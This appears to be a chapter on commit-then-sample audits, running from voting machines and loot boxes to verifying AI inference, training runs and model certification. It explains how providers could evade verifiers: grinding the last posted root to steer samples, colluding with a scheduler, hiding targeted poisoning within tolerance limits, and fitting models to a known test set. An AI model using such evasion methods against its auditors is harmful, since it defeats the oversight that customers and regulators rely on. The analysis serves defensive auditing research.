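### Testing a voting machine that might cheat

In these examples, everybody learns the result of the draw at once. The Benaloh challenge, which Josh Benaloh proposed in 2006, instead hides the choice of whether to cast or test a ballot from the voting machine until the machine has committed to an encrypted ballot. This protects voters from a machine that encrypts a vote for the wrong candidate, which they couldn't detect from the encrypted ballot.

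1. The voter enters her choice.
2. The machine encrypts it and gives her the encrypted ballot. This is the commitment, since the machine can no longer change what the ballot contains.
3. The voter either casts the ballot or tells the machine to open it.
4. If the machine opens the ballot, she checks it, throws it away and starts again.

She can't cast an opened ballot because she could use it to prove to a vote buyer how she voted.

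Voters need to know how often to test the machine before casting a vote. Culnane and Teague modelled this choice as a game in 2016 and concluded that authorities can't give voters a sensible strategy. If the number of tests is limited, they argued, a rigged machine can safely cheat in the last round, when the voter has to cast. The voter should therefore cast one round earlier, but then the machine can cheat there, and so on back to the first round. Jamroga shows in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* that this argument fails at the second-to-last round, because the voter can still test there and cheating is therefore risky.

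Jamroga's worked example allows at most one test. Whoever rigged the machine gains 1 from an altered vote and loses 4 if a test exposes the rigging. The voter gains 2 if her vote goes through correctly, loses 3 if the machine alters it, and loses 1 for running a test. Each cell gives the voter's payoff first.

| | Machine cheats in round 1 | Machine cheats in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter casts in round 1** | −3, 1 | 2, 0 |
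| **Voter tests, then casts in round 2** | −1, −4 | −4, 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the voter casts immediately. Cheating in round 1 earns the attacker *q* − 4(1 − *q*) on average, and cheating in round 2 earns 1 − *q*. The two payoffs are equal at *q* = 5/6, which is the voter's Nash strategy. In equilibrium, the machine cheats in round 1 with probability 3/4. The voter's payoff is then −7/4 (Jamroga prints −7/6, but the terms sum to −7/4), so she would do better not to use the system.

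Jamroga argues that a Stackelberg game fits better, because an attacker can study how often voters test while voters know little about the attacker. If the voter casts immediately with a probability *q* slightly below 5/6, the attacker prefers to cheat in round 2. The voter's payoff is then 6*q* − 4, which approaches 1 as *q* approaches 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the attacker loses nothing by cheating in round 1 instead, which would reduce the voter's payoff to about −2.7. No value of *q* is therefore best, but *q* = 0.8 already gives the voter a payoff of 0.8. Jamroga advises voters to test at a fixed, fairly low rate and says authorities could limit each voter to one test.

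Limiting each voter to one test simplifies the strategy but greatly weakens it in this model. A voter who has used her test must cast the next ballot, so the machine can alter that ballot without risk. At *q* = 0.8, the machine alters one vote in five and nobody catches it.

With the same payoffs and no limit on tests, the voter could do better by testing each ballot with a fixed probability above 20%, the threshold the deterrence inequality gives for a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. The attacker would then expect to lose by cheating in any round. At a 25% rate, the voter would make one test for every three votes cast, and her payoff would be about 1.67. As Culnane and Teague point out, this is not a Nash equilibrium, because a voter facing an honest machine would rather skip the tests. But a voter who sticks to her rate is better off, like the inspector who commits.

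Jamroga cites studies suggesting that few voters test their ballots and even fewer complete the test correctly. Rare tests can still expose large-scale fraud. If voters test one ballot in 100, and the machine alters 1,000 ballots with no information about which will be tested, the chance that none of the altered ballots is tested is about 0.00004. However, a voter who finds a wrong vote may have trouble convincing anyone else, because the opened ballot proves what the machine encrypted but not which candidate she entered.

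### Cut-and-choose and covert security

The Benaloh challenge is an example of cut-and-choose, a technique named after the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In a typical protocol, one party prepares ten sealed copies of something, and the other opens nine at random and uses the tenth. If one copy is faulty, the second party has a 9/10 chance of finding it.

Covert security accepts a detection rate of this kind instead of preventing all cheating. A party can cheat in any way, but the other side catches it with a known probability. Protocols with this guarantee are faster than those that make cheating impossible, and the guarantee is enough when a party has a reputation to lose.

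*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a company that gives dietary advice with a machine-learning model certified by a regulator. The company wants to keep the model secret, and the user wants to keep her health data secret. Secure multi-party computation lets them compute the advice without showing each other their inputs, but by itself it doesn't stop the company from entering a model other than the certified one.

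To prevent a switch, the company hashes the certified model in many different ways, each numbered with an index, and publishes all the results as its commitment. The user secretly picks an index, and the computation gives her the advice and the hash for that index, which it calculates from the model the company actually entered. If this hash differs from the published one, she knows the company switched the model.

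Two different models give different hashes for almost half of the indices, so one check catches a switch with probability just under 1/2, even if the company changed only one parameter. A parity check works similarly. If two strings of bits differ in even one position, a random subset of positions contains an odd number of differences half the time.

If the company uses a switched model with ten users, its chance of escaping detection is about 1/2¹⁰, or one in a thousand. Agrawal and colleagues can also repeat the check within one computation to reduce that chance to 2^−σ for any chosen σ. They report that the single check runs up to 60 times faster than it would with the standard hash function SHA-3. The deterrence inequality suggests that a detection rate of 1/2 is often enough, because the sanction then only has to match the gain.

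The user still has to convince other people that the company cheated. Asharov and Orlandi therefore introduced publicly verifiable covert security, in which a party that catches a cheater also gets evidence that anyone can check. Usually the parties sign their messages, so a cheater's signature proves what it sent, and nobody can frame an honest party without forging its signature. The cheater must sign before it learns what the other party will test. Otherwise it could abort the protocol whenever a test was about to expose it.

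### Official lotteries and automated decisions

A public body can't always publish everything the way the IETF does. Visa lottery applications contain private data, and a tax office that published its rule for choosing whom to audit would help people evade audits. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, describes a scheme for these cases. The agency commits to a secret seed and its decision rule, then later combines the seed with a public random value to make the final seed, as in the 5% check. It gives each applicant their result with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule and the final seed produced it.

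Kroll and colleagues call the aim procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone. The commitment to the rule keeps officials from changing it once they see who has applied, or using a special version for one person. The public value guards against repeating the draw to get a different result, and the agency has to commit to the list of applicants before that value appears.

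The same method works for decisions that involve no chance, such as approving a loan. The agency leaves out the seed and proves only that it applied the committed rule to the applicant's data. However, a rule that discriminates against one group can pass every check, so a court or oversight body may still need to see the rule.

### Checking the odds of a loot box

Loot boxes in video games give players random rewards, often for money. Apple has required games in its store to state the odds since 2017, and Google followed in 2019, but players can't see whether a game follows its stated odds. If a company claims that 3% of boxes contain a rare item and the true figure is 1.5%, players need to open about 653 boxes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to pay for these themselves or rely on records that others choose to share.

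Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Loot-box Probability Without Source-code Disclosure*, propose a way to test a loot box's odds without buying any boxes or publishing the program. They use a functional commitment, which fixes a secret function and lets its owner later prove individual results without revealing anything else about the function. The company commits to the function that decides what a box contains, and names a future beacon value and a public rule for turning that value into test cases. Each test case includes a random number and details such as a player's level. After the beacon value is released, the company publishes the function's result for each case with a proof.

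The company committed to the function before the test cases existed, so players only have to count the wins. At a 3% win rate, about 20 of the 653 test draws should win, and the test rejects the company's claim if 12 or fewer do.

Wang and colleagues ran the test 100 times on each of three dishonest games, all with stated odds of 3%. It exposed the game 96 times when the true odds were 1%, 85 times at 1.5% and 51 times at 2%. A company that cuts the odds by a third therefore has about an even chance of passing. An honest game will also fail roughly one test in 20.

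Random test cases can also miss a function that gives bad odds to only a few players. Wang and colleagues suggest letting players try a limited number of free draws with their own details. Without the limit, players could work out the secret function.

When a player opens a real box, the result has to appear immediately, so the game can't wait for a beacon. Instead, the company picks a secret value, hashes it repeatedly and gives the player the last hash. For each box, the player sends a fresh random number and the company reveals the previous hash in the chain. Together, the two values determine what the box contains. The player can hash the revealed value to check that it belongs to the chain, but couldn't have computed it earlier.

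The company still learns the result first, and Wang and colleagues assume that it won't stop the protocol if it dislikes that result. Their software also isn't ready for a large game. Running times were practical for functions of about 30 to 60 logic gates, and their implementation of the more general commitment scheme doesn't yet hide the function completely.

### Who holds the evidence and who makes the draw

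All these procedures fix something before the random choice so nobody can change it afterwards. They differ in who supplies the randomness and whether anyone has to keep it secret.

| Use | Who holds the evidence | Who supplies the randomness | Is the draw secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election audit | Counties, which store the ballots | Officials or members of the public with dice | No |
| Committee selection | Everyone, since the list is public | Lotteries and similar events | No |
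| Benaloh challenge | The voting machine | The voter | Until the machine has encrypted the vote |
| Check for a switched model | The company | The user | The company doesn't learn the index |
| Official lottery with a secret seed | The agency | The agency and a public source | The final seed can stay secret |
| Test of loot-box odds | The game company | A beacon | No |
| Opening a loot box | The game company | The company and the player | The company's value is secret until the player sends theirs |

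Secrecy matters when the party being tested still has to act after the random choice. A county uploads its records before the dice are rolled, so the roll can be public. But a voting machine that has not yet encrypted the ballot could cheat undetected if it could predict that the voter would cast it.

The 5% check on AI requests needs the same secrecy, but the company also has to prove to others that it chose honestly. A voter tests the machine for her own protection, so she can toss a coin in private without having to prove the result to anyone.

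## Random spot checks of model training and inference

Customers of an AI company see the answers but not the computation behind them. The company could save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantisation). It could also bill for more tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) than it processed. Customers can't rerun every answer to check, because large models need expensive hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would make reruns unnecessary, but *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that they take minutes of computation per query for large language models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues also consider existing proof systems too computationally demanding in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

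Commit-then-sample requires much less computation, because the verifier recomputes only a random few of the intermediate results that the provider has committed to. The provider must commit for every answer before it learns which answers the verifier will open. Otherwise, as Liu (2026) points out in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, it can use the advertised model for the verifier's tests and a cheaper one for other users.

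### What 200 checks can find

Suppose a provider divides a computation into 10,000 segments, falsifies 100 of them and commits to all the results. The verifier then picks 200 segments at random and recomputes them. On average two of these are false, and the chance that at least one is false is

1 − C(9,900, 200) / C(10,000, 200) ≈ 0.869.

The provider therefore escapes detection about 13% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the verifier would have to open about 450 segments. If the provider falsifies only ten segments, 200 checks have an 18% chance of finding at least one of them. If it falsifies only one, the chance is 2%.

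These figures assume that the verifier recognises every false segment it recomputes and never rejects an honest one. If it recognises only half of the false segments, its chance of catching the provider falls from 87% to about 63%. If it wrongly rejects one honest segment in 200, an honest provider also fails the audit about 63% of the time.

### An inference audit from start to finish

*VeriLLM* is designed for networks in which strangers rent out their graphics processors (GPUs). A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The lists of numbers passed between layers are called hidden states. VeriLLM cuts the stack into segments and assigns each segment to a group of machines. A scheduler picks one machine per group to compute the answer and several others to verify it.

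1. The computing machine works out its segment's hidden states for each token. It sends them to the scheduler with a signed Merkle root, in which every single number is an entry.
2. Once the answer is complete, the verifiers recompute the hidden states.
3. Each verifier posts a Merkle root of its own results for the last token on a blockchain.
4. The scheduler then sends the verifiers the original results. Each verifier compares them with its own and commits to a verdict.
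5. A seed computed from the posted roots selects positions in the list of numbers.
6. The verifiers open their verdicts and the numbers at those positions. A program on the blockchain compares these numbers with the original ones.

Verifying takes less time than answering because a model has to write one token at a time but can read many in parallel, and the verifiers already have the whole text. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, generating the answer took 1,278 milliseconds and verifying it took 33, or about 2.6% as long. This is somewhat more than the 1% that VeriLLM claims.

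Since the verifiers are supposed to recompute everything, the random sample mainly catches those that approve the answer without doing the work. Such a verifier has no genuine numbers to reveal, but it could get them from a colluding verifier of the next segment, which receives the same numbers as input.

The verifiers decide by majority, and a rejected provider can appeal once to a larger committee. In VeriLLM's example, an accepted provider earns 6, a rejected one loses 2, and one that appeals and fails loses 10 in total. An appeal with success probability *p* earns on average 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is better than the −2 from not appealing only if *p* is above one half. If most verifiers in the network are honest, only honest providers have a better than even chance of winning an appeal.

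### The last party to post

VeriLLM describes the seed in two ways. In the security analysis, the seed is simply a hash of all the posted roots:

*R* = Hash(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ).

According to a lemma stated without proof, if the hash behaves like a random oracle, no participant can predict the sampled positions when it commits. This is wrong for the last participant to post. It can see all the other roots, so it can compute *R* for any root it is considering and post the one that gives the best sample. A random oracle only prevents participants from guessing an output without computing it.

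The last participant to post can also try many roots, because changing one number by no more than a rounding error gives a completely different root and stays within the tolerance for such errors. Suppose a verifier posts 3,584 numbers, a tenth of them wrong, and the seed selects 36. A fair draw would miss all the wrong numbers with probability 0.9³⁶, or about 0.023, so the verifier would find a root that avoids them after about 44 attempts on average. In the example with 10,000 segments, a provider that posted last would need only about eight attempts.

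In VeriLLM's protocol description, the scheduler instead computes the seed by applying its verifiable random function (VRF) to the roots. The last verifier can no longer test its options because it doesn't have the scheduler's secret key. In VeriLLM's experiments, removing the VRF made collusion succeed 6.4 times as often. But the scheduler can still compute the seed for any set of roots. If it cooperates with the last verifier, or secretly runs that verifier itself, it can try as many roots as it likes, and the proof for the chosen one will be valid. VeriLLM lists a dishonest scheduler among the threats it considers, but its analysis doesn't cover this form of collusion.

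*OVIG*, the protocol for auditing training, avoids this problem because its seed also includes a public value, such as a beacon output, that appears only after the provider has posted its roots. VeriLLM could use the same fix if it named the beacon round in advance and accepted only one set of roots per task.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error. Under OVIG, the customer publishes the starting model, the data, the batch order, the random seeds and all other settings, so the provider has no legitimate choices left to make.

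The provider saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to the sequence of saved states. Each state is both the end of one interval and the start of the next, so the provider can't assemble the record from unrelated runs without leaving a break. The first state must match the customer's starting model, and the last must match the delivered model. For each selected interval, a committee starts from the saved state, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved state.

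OVIG estimates its overhead for a run of a million steps with a saved state every 2,000 steps, which gives 500 intervals. Five committee members each replay 25 of them, and the whole system adds 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 steps takes about 46 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 91 terabytes if it were saved after every step.

A provider that falsifies a single interval has only a 5% chance of being caught, so OVIG also requires a deposit. In the example, the deposit is about $493 at a 5% audit rate and $2,436 at 1%. These amounts are meant to deter cheating that gains about $24, roughly what a provider might save on computing. They would not deter someone who expected to earn a million dollars from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later.

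### Why honest computers disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among many processing units, and different GPUs split them differently.

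Comparing hashes of the results is useless because a change in the last digit changes the whole hash. Comparing the generated texts doesn't work either, because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts may have nothing in common after that. Auditors instead take the provider's tokens as given and compare only the numbers the model computes for them.

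In VeriLLM's experiments, an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 ran the same model, and 1,240 of 3,584 hidden-state values matched exactly. When the RTX 5090 ran a quantised version instead, only 29 matched. VeriLLM sets limits on several measures of disagreement, such as how many values differ in their order of magnitude. With the chosen limits, the test misses 0.15% of attacks and rejects 1.9% of honest results. Making one limit stricter reduces missed attacks to 0.03% but raises rejected honest results to 5.2%.

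A false-alarm rate of 1.9% is high if cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 answers in a million are false. The test would flag nearly all of them, but also about 19,000 honest answers, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be wrong. A majority vote among verifiers reduces false alarms only if the verifiers' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they use the same type of GPU.

*TOPLOC* (2025) reports no false positives or false negatives in its own tests on different types of GPU. According to *VeriLLM*, TOPLOC stores a 258-byte code for the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens.

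OVIG sets its limits by having ten types of GPU repeat the same honest training. The verifier computes gradients on the same batch at its own end point and the provider's, and compares them parameter by parameter. OVIG records the largest honest difference for each parameter, summarises these differences by percentiles, and multiplies the resulting limits by three.

The safety factor is needed because a single rejected interval fails the whole audit. Without it, the limits rejected up to 0.433% of honest steps, and at that rate an honest provider would fail an audit of 200 steps about 58% of the time. With it, the limits rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals in most tests on new settings, and 1.1% in the worst case, on a different dataset.

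### How much cheating fits inside a tolerance

Providers aren't punished for changes within the limits, so an attacker who knows the limits can stay just below them. OVIG tests this with an attacker who wants the model to give particular wrong answers. At each training step, the attacker shifts the model slightly towards those answers, as far as the limits allow. The experiment uses 100 examples that the model gets right by a narrow margin.

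100 steps of this attack changed 86% of the answers in a language model with 4 billion parameters when there were no limits, but none under OVIG's limits. Under those limits, the wrong answer's score rose by about 0.000003 on average, compared with 0.6 without them. Ordinary benchmark scores would not have revealed the attack, since in a separate experiment they barely changed even when it succeeded on all ten targets.

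Over 100 steps, the restricted attack achieved a median of about 0.0014% of the increase it needed to change the answer. Real training runs are much longer. If the effects of each step added up evenly, the attacker would achieve about 14% of the needed increase over a million steps. The effects might instead add up faster or largely cancel out, and OVIG's experiments don't show which.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the size of the tolerance. OVIG compares its method with a rule that limits only the overall distance between the two sets of parameters, which can miss a large change to a few parameters. When the provider saved its state every 2,000 steps, the attack always evaded the distance rule on the 4-billion-parameter model and on an image classifier, and evaded it 11% of the time on BERT, an older language model. The attack never succeeded against OVIG's method.

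### Auditing a secret model

Commercial providers usually keep their models secret, so outsiders can't recompute the answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider does the recomputation itself and proves the result. The provider first commits to a high-precision version of its model. With every answer, it also commits to the scores from which it chose each token. In practice it can store only the top candidates, which takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models.

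An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, then immediately asks for a proof. The provider runs the high-precision model over the same tokens inside an enclave, a part of a processor that is shielded from the machine's owner. The enclave releases only how far the recorded scores were from the recomputed ones. Producing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but fewer than one request in 100,000 needs one. Logging every answer slows the service by 0.3% to 1%.

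Guo and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities and measure the distance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. They flag an answer if too many of its tokens have a large distance. In the table, BF16 is the 16-bit number format that the provider promises, and FP8 is an 8-bit format that costs less to run.

| Promised model | What the provider runs | Tokens with distance above 0.1 | Answers flagged |
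|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | The model in BF16 | 0.017% | Under 0.001% (estimate) |
| LLaMA3-70B | The model in FP8 | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | The 8B model | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The model in BF16 | 0.17% | Under 0.001% (estimate) |
| Qwen3-32B | The model in FP8 | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | The 14B model | 28% | 96–97% |

No honest answer failed in a test of a few thousand, so Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rates by extrapolating from the most extreme honest results.

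One proposal is to run about 3,000 audits a day and reject a provider if at least four answers fail in a day. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit of such a request detects the cheating only 1% of the time, the provider has about a 35% chance of being rejected on any one day. It is almost certain to be rejected within a month.

The daily rule does much worse against a provider that cheats less often. Suppose it uses FP8 for 1% of requests, and an audit recognises 1.3% of those. The auditor then expects 0.39 failures a day, and the chance of four or more on at least one day in a month is only about 2%. Adding up the month's results would work much better, because the auditor would expect about 12 failures from this provider and at most 0.9 from an honest one. Rejecting providers with eight or more failures in a month would catch this one about 90% of the time, and would reject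 an honest provider about once in 200,000 months.

These checks work only if the provider can't recognise the auditor. Otherwise, it can run the right model just for the auditor, and its commitments will still pass the checks. A beacon could instead pick from all the answers the provider has committed to, including those given to real customers. But the auditor would then need to see those customers' prompts, unless the proof kept them hidden.

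The method should also expose a provider that bills for invented tokens, because the provider would have to supply scores for those tokens that match what the real model computes. Guo and colleagues derived this from their definitions but did not test it.

### Checking a public model quickly

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a customer who buys answers from one can help check them. *CommitLLM*, which LambdaClass developed with a cryptography centre at the University of Buenos Aires, uses this to avoid both enclaves and full reruns. The centre announced it on 10 April (CCSD, 2026). With each answer, the provider returns a receipt that commits the provider to the prompt, the settings, the random values used to choose tokens, the token count and a record of the computation. When a customer challenges an answer, the provider opens the tokens and layers the customer asks for.

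Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a method that Freivalds published in 1977 can check these products with far less computation. To check a provider's claim that *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a table of model parameters and *x* is a list of inputs, the verifier picks a secret random list *r* and computes *u* = *rW* once. For each claim, the verifier checks whether *r*·*y* equals *u*·*x*. Both sides equal *rWx* if the claim is true, and a false claim almost never passes. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, each check takes 16,384 multiplications, while recomputing *Wx* takes 67 million.

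The list *r* must stay secret because a provider that knew it could construct a wrong *y* that passes. The verifier also needs *W*, or some proof about it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a commitment to secret parameters is not enough for this check.

The models in LambdaClass' tests store their numbers as 8-bit integers. Adding integers needs no rounding, so the check of the large products needs no tolerance for rounding error. The attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens, uses rounded arithmetic. In tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context, over 99.8% of the attention values were within one unit of the expected integer, and the worst were off by 8 or 9. A provider could hide small changes within this range. LambdaClass reports these differences and the protocol's overhead, but no detection rates from simulated attacks.

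CCSD reports that recording adds 12–14% overhead during generation. Checking one token of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor if the verifier examines ten layers, and LambdaClass reports about 10 milliseconds for a full check. If the verifier picks ten of the model's 80 layers at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of examining a particular layer that the provider has tampered with.

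Choosing carefully which intermediate results to commit to can also reduce the overhead of logging. In their own protocol, Anchuri and colleagues commit only to 192 tables of intermediate values, each with 64 rows and 4,096 columns.

All of these checks also need a rule for choosing tokens. VeriLLM describes an attack in which a small model generates the answer and the large model only processes it once to produce genuine hidden states. The verifier can detect this by checking whether the large model would have chosen the same tokens. But if the model chooses tokens at random, the check also depends on where the random numbers came from.

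### Making dishonest training unprofitable

Early proof-of-learning schemes tried to prove that someone had trained a model honestly. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer recorded the model's state at intervals, and the verifier recomputed the largest changes because they seemed the most suspicious. Attackers then learned to forge records with no suspiciously large changes and to keep their errors within the verifier's tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites later work arguing that proving a scheme secure against every attack would first require solving hard problems in learning theory.

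Zhao and colleagues aim to make cheating unprofitable, which is an easier goal. The trainer is given the random seeds for the training run, and the verifier recomputes stages picked at random. Because the seeds are fixed, an honest trainer's own random choices can't make its results differ from the verifier's. The seeds also prevent someone from passing off an existing model as new work, because its training would not have followed them. They can also depend on the trainer's identity, to stop people from stealing each other's work.

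A little checking can be enough because a trainer who skips more stages saves more but is also more likely to be caught. For a run of *E* passes through the data, checking takes on the order of (log *E*)/*E* of the computation used for training. With a deposit about as large as the reward, this fraction falls to the order of 1/*E*, so the number of passes to recheck doesn't grow with the length of the run.

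However, fixed seeds do not remove rounding differences between machines. Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small to allow any worthwhile attack. OVIG's measurements show that some tolerance is necessary on ordinary GPUs, even when the seeds and data order are the same.

Like the inspector, their verifiers are tempted to stop checking once everyone behaves. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a "capture-the-flag" protocol, which gives verifiers a reason to keep working even if no trainer ever cheats. As with OVIG's deposits, the incentives are aimed at people who want to save money, and a saboteur may be willing to accept the financial loss.

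### Sampling the traffic of a data centre

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check each other's data centres, but would not trust each other's hardware or records. Cankaya proposes a system for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Cankaya published the draft partly to attract criticism.

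In this design, simple devices called network taps copy the traffic between the data centre's computers and hash it, so the provider does not decide what goes into the log. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the traffic itself. Later, the verifier picks random parts of the record, which the owner must enter into a sealed computer system with no outside connections. This system reruns the work and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the data centre was running an approved model.

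Cankaya argues that sampling is enough because a state that breaks the agreement wants to stay hidden, and a single detection would expose it. But a mismatch can also come from an innocent error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit or software misjudging an unusual case. A system that examined a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms daily. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with each stage revealing more until they can tell an error from a violation.

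The system is supposed to use existing components and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It also needs guards, cameras and cable inspections, because a tap records nothing about a computer connected by another route.

### Work that was never logged

If all the sampled results pass, the verifier can conclude that the provider probably did most of the committed work as it claimed, within the tolerance. In the example with 10,000 segments, 200 clean checks are good evidence against 500 false segments but almost no evidence against five. The checks also don't show whether the model is accurate or fair.

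Even checking every segment would reveal nothing about work outside the record. *Seal, Then Sample* states this limit for its own proofs of language-model computations, which can cover a whole committed computation but don't prove how much physical computation took place. A company could log all its customers' requests correctly and still train an undeclared model on other machines.

How serious this is depends on who receives the results. Customers can refuse an answer that comes without a receipt, so a provider can't easily leave their requests out of the log. Under OVIG, secret training can't change the delivered model unless the provider also falsifies the record, because the committed sequence has to end with that model. But nobody outside the company expects output from a secret training run, so nobody there will notice a missing receipt. Finding such work requires evidence from outside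 the log. Cankaya's proposal includes accounting for the data centre's computing resources, wiping memory and monitoring the building, so that hidden work would have to leave a discrepancy elsewhere.

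## Testing a model on data drawn after it is fixed

A company can run exactly the model it promised and still serve its customers badly if that model is inaccurate or unfair. Auditors check for this by running the model on a test set, a list of cases with known answers. A company that wants to keep its model secret can commit to it and give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model got, say, at least 95% of the test set right.

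Luck and colleagues show that such a proof can be valid and still mislead. In their main example, an insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims, and saves money whenever it denies one. The commitment stops the company from swapping models after the audit. But if the company saw the test set before it committed, it can pass with a model that denies nearly every claim outside that set.

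### A correct proof about the wrong cases

The proof covers only one list of cases. Suppose the list has 1,000 claims, and the model has memorised the right answers to those and denies all others. It scores 100%, and the company can give a valid proof of that score. Soundness only stops the company from proving a false score, and this score is true. But the auditor wants to know how the model will treat claims it has never seen.

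Also asking for a proof that the company trained the model by an approved procedure doesn't help the auditor, because the company chooses the training data. It can follow the procedure exactly while using data designed to make the model behave well on the test set and badly elsewhere. With this method, Luck and colleagues produced models with over 99% accuracy on the test set and under 30% on fresh cases from the same population.

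They ran the accuracy attack on six public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. For each dataset, they set aside 30% of the records to measure real performance and used 1,000 as the auditor's test set (500 for the smallest dataset). They trained decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and averaged ten runs. In all six datasets, accuracy stayed high on the test set and fell on fresh records. The attack worked even when the company knew only a small part of the test set.

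A similar attack on three of the datasets defeated a fairness audit, which compared how often men and women received a favourable decision. The gap between the two rates was close to zero on the test set and close to 100 percentage points on fresh records.

The evidence is strongest for decision trees, for which Luck and colleagues also prove that the attack works. With XGBoost, which combines many trees, the attack succeeded in five runs on each of three datasets. Neural networks were harder to manipulate. On the employment data they averaged 88.8% accuracy on the test set and 69.8% on fresh records, so an auditor who required 95% would have rejected them. Luck and colleagues call these results preliminary, and none of the experiments used a language model.

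Standard statistical tests did not detect the manipulated training data. Welch's t-test checks whether two sets of data have the same average, and Levene's test checks whether they have the same spread. At the usual setting, each wrongly flags about 5% of honest datasets, but neither flagged any of the manipulated ones. The manipulated data resembled the test set more closely than honest data did. An auditor might find this suspicious, but the company could make the match less close at some extra risk of failing the audit.

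Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, although their cryptography is sound. Three either rely on the provider to choose its data honestly or let it supply the audit data. The other three don't specify when the provider first sees the test set, and their papers suggest using public datasets, which the provider could study in advance. Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge*, also warn that platforms could easily fool regulators who rely on public datasets.

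### Commit, sample, prove

Changing the order of the steps fixes this problem. One of the three resistant schemes, by Kang and colleagues, already did this. Luck and colleagues call their general version of this fix commit-sample-prove.

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a test set at random from the population of interest and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test.

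Their main theorem assumes that the test rarely fails a model that meets the required standard and rarely passes one that misses even a slightly looser standard. If so, then even when the provider cheats, the protocol makes these mistakes no more often than the test does, apart from a small added chance of fooling the proof system.

If a commitment had only one possible opening, the model would be fixed before the draw, so the provider couldn't have fitted it to the test set. Hash commitments usually have other openings that nobody can feasibly find, so the theorem needs a longer argument. Suppose the audit is repeated from the same commitment with a second, independent test set. If the provider passes both times, a mathematical procedure can extract the model used in each proof. If the models differ, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which contradicts binding. If they are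 the same, the second test set is independent of that model, and a bad model would probably have failed on it.

For accuracy, let *t* be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow and *d* a safety margin. The model passes if its error rate on *n* random cases is at most *t* + *d*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the sample can mislead:

Pr[sample error and true error differ by *d* or more] ≤ 2exp(−2*nd*²).

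With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007. If *t* is 5%, the model passes with up to 7% errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then fails with probability at most 0.0007, and one with a true rate above 9% passes with at most the same probability. A model with a true rate between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. A pass therefore gives the auditor high confidence that the true rate is at most 9%, but not that it is at most 5%.

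Halving the margin requires four times as many cases:

| Test cases | Margin *d* | Highest sample error that passes | Conclusion about true error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 9% | At most 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | At most 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | At most 7% |
| 160,000 | 0.005 | 5.5% | At most 6% |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger sample size than is necessary here because it holds for every possible error rate. When errors are as rare as in this example, an exact calculation shows that about 2,000 cases would keep both risks below 0.001 with the margin of 0.02.

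The 0.0007 is the chance that a bad model passes one audit. If a provider could submit 1,000 different bad models, each with a fresh test set, the bound would allow a chance of almost one half that at least one passes. Repeated submission is another form of redrawing, so the auditor should limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

Fairness audits need more data because their precision depends on the size of the smaller group. To compare approval rates between two groups, Luck and colleagues use the bound 4exp(−2*md*²), where *m* is the number of test cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of 10,000 cases, *m* is 500, and at *d* = 0.02 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. To get it below 0.001 at the same *d*, the auditor would need about 10,400 cases from the smaller group, or roughly 207,000 in total if that group can't be sampled separately.

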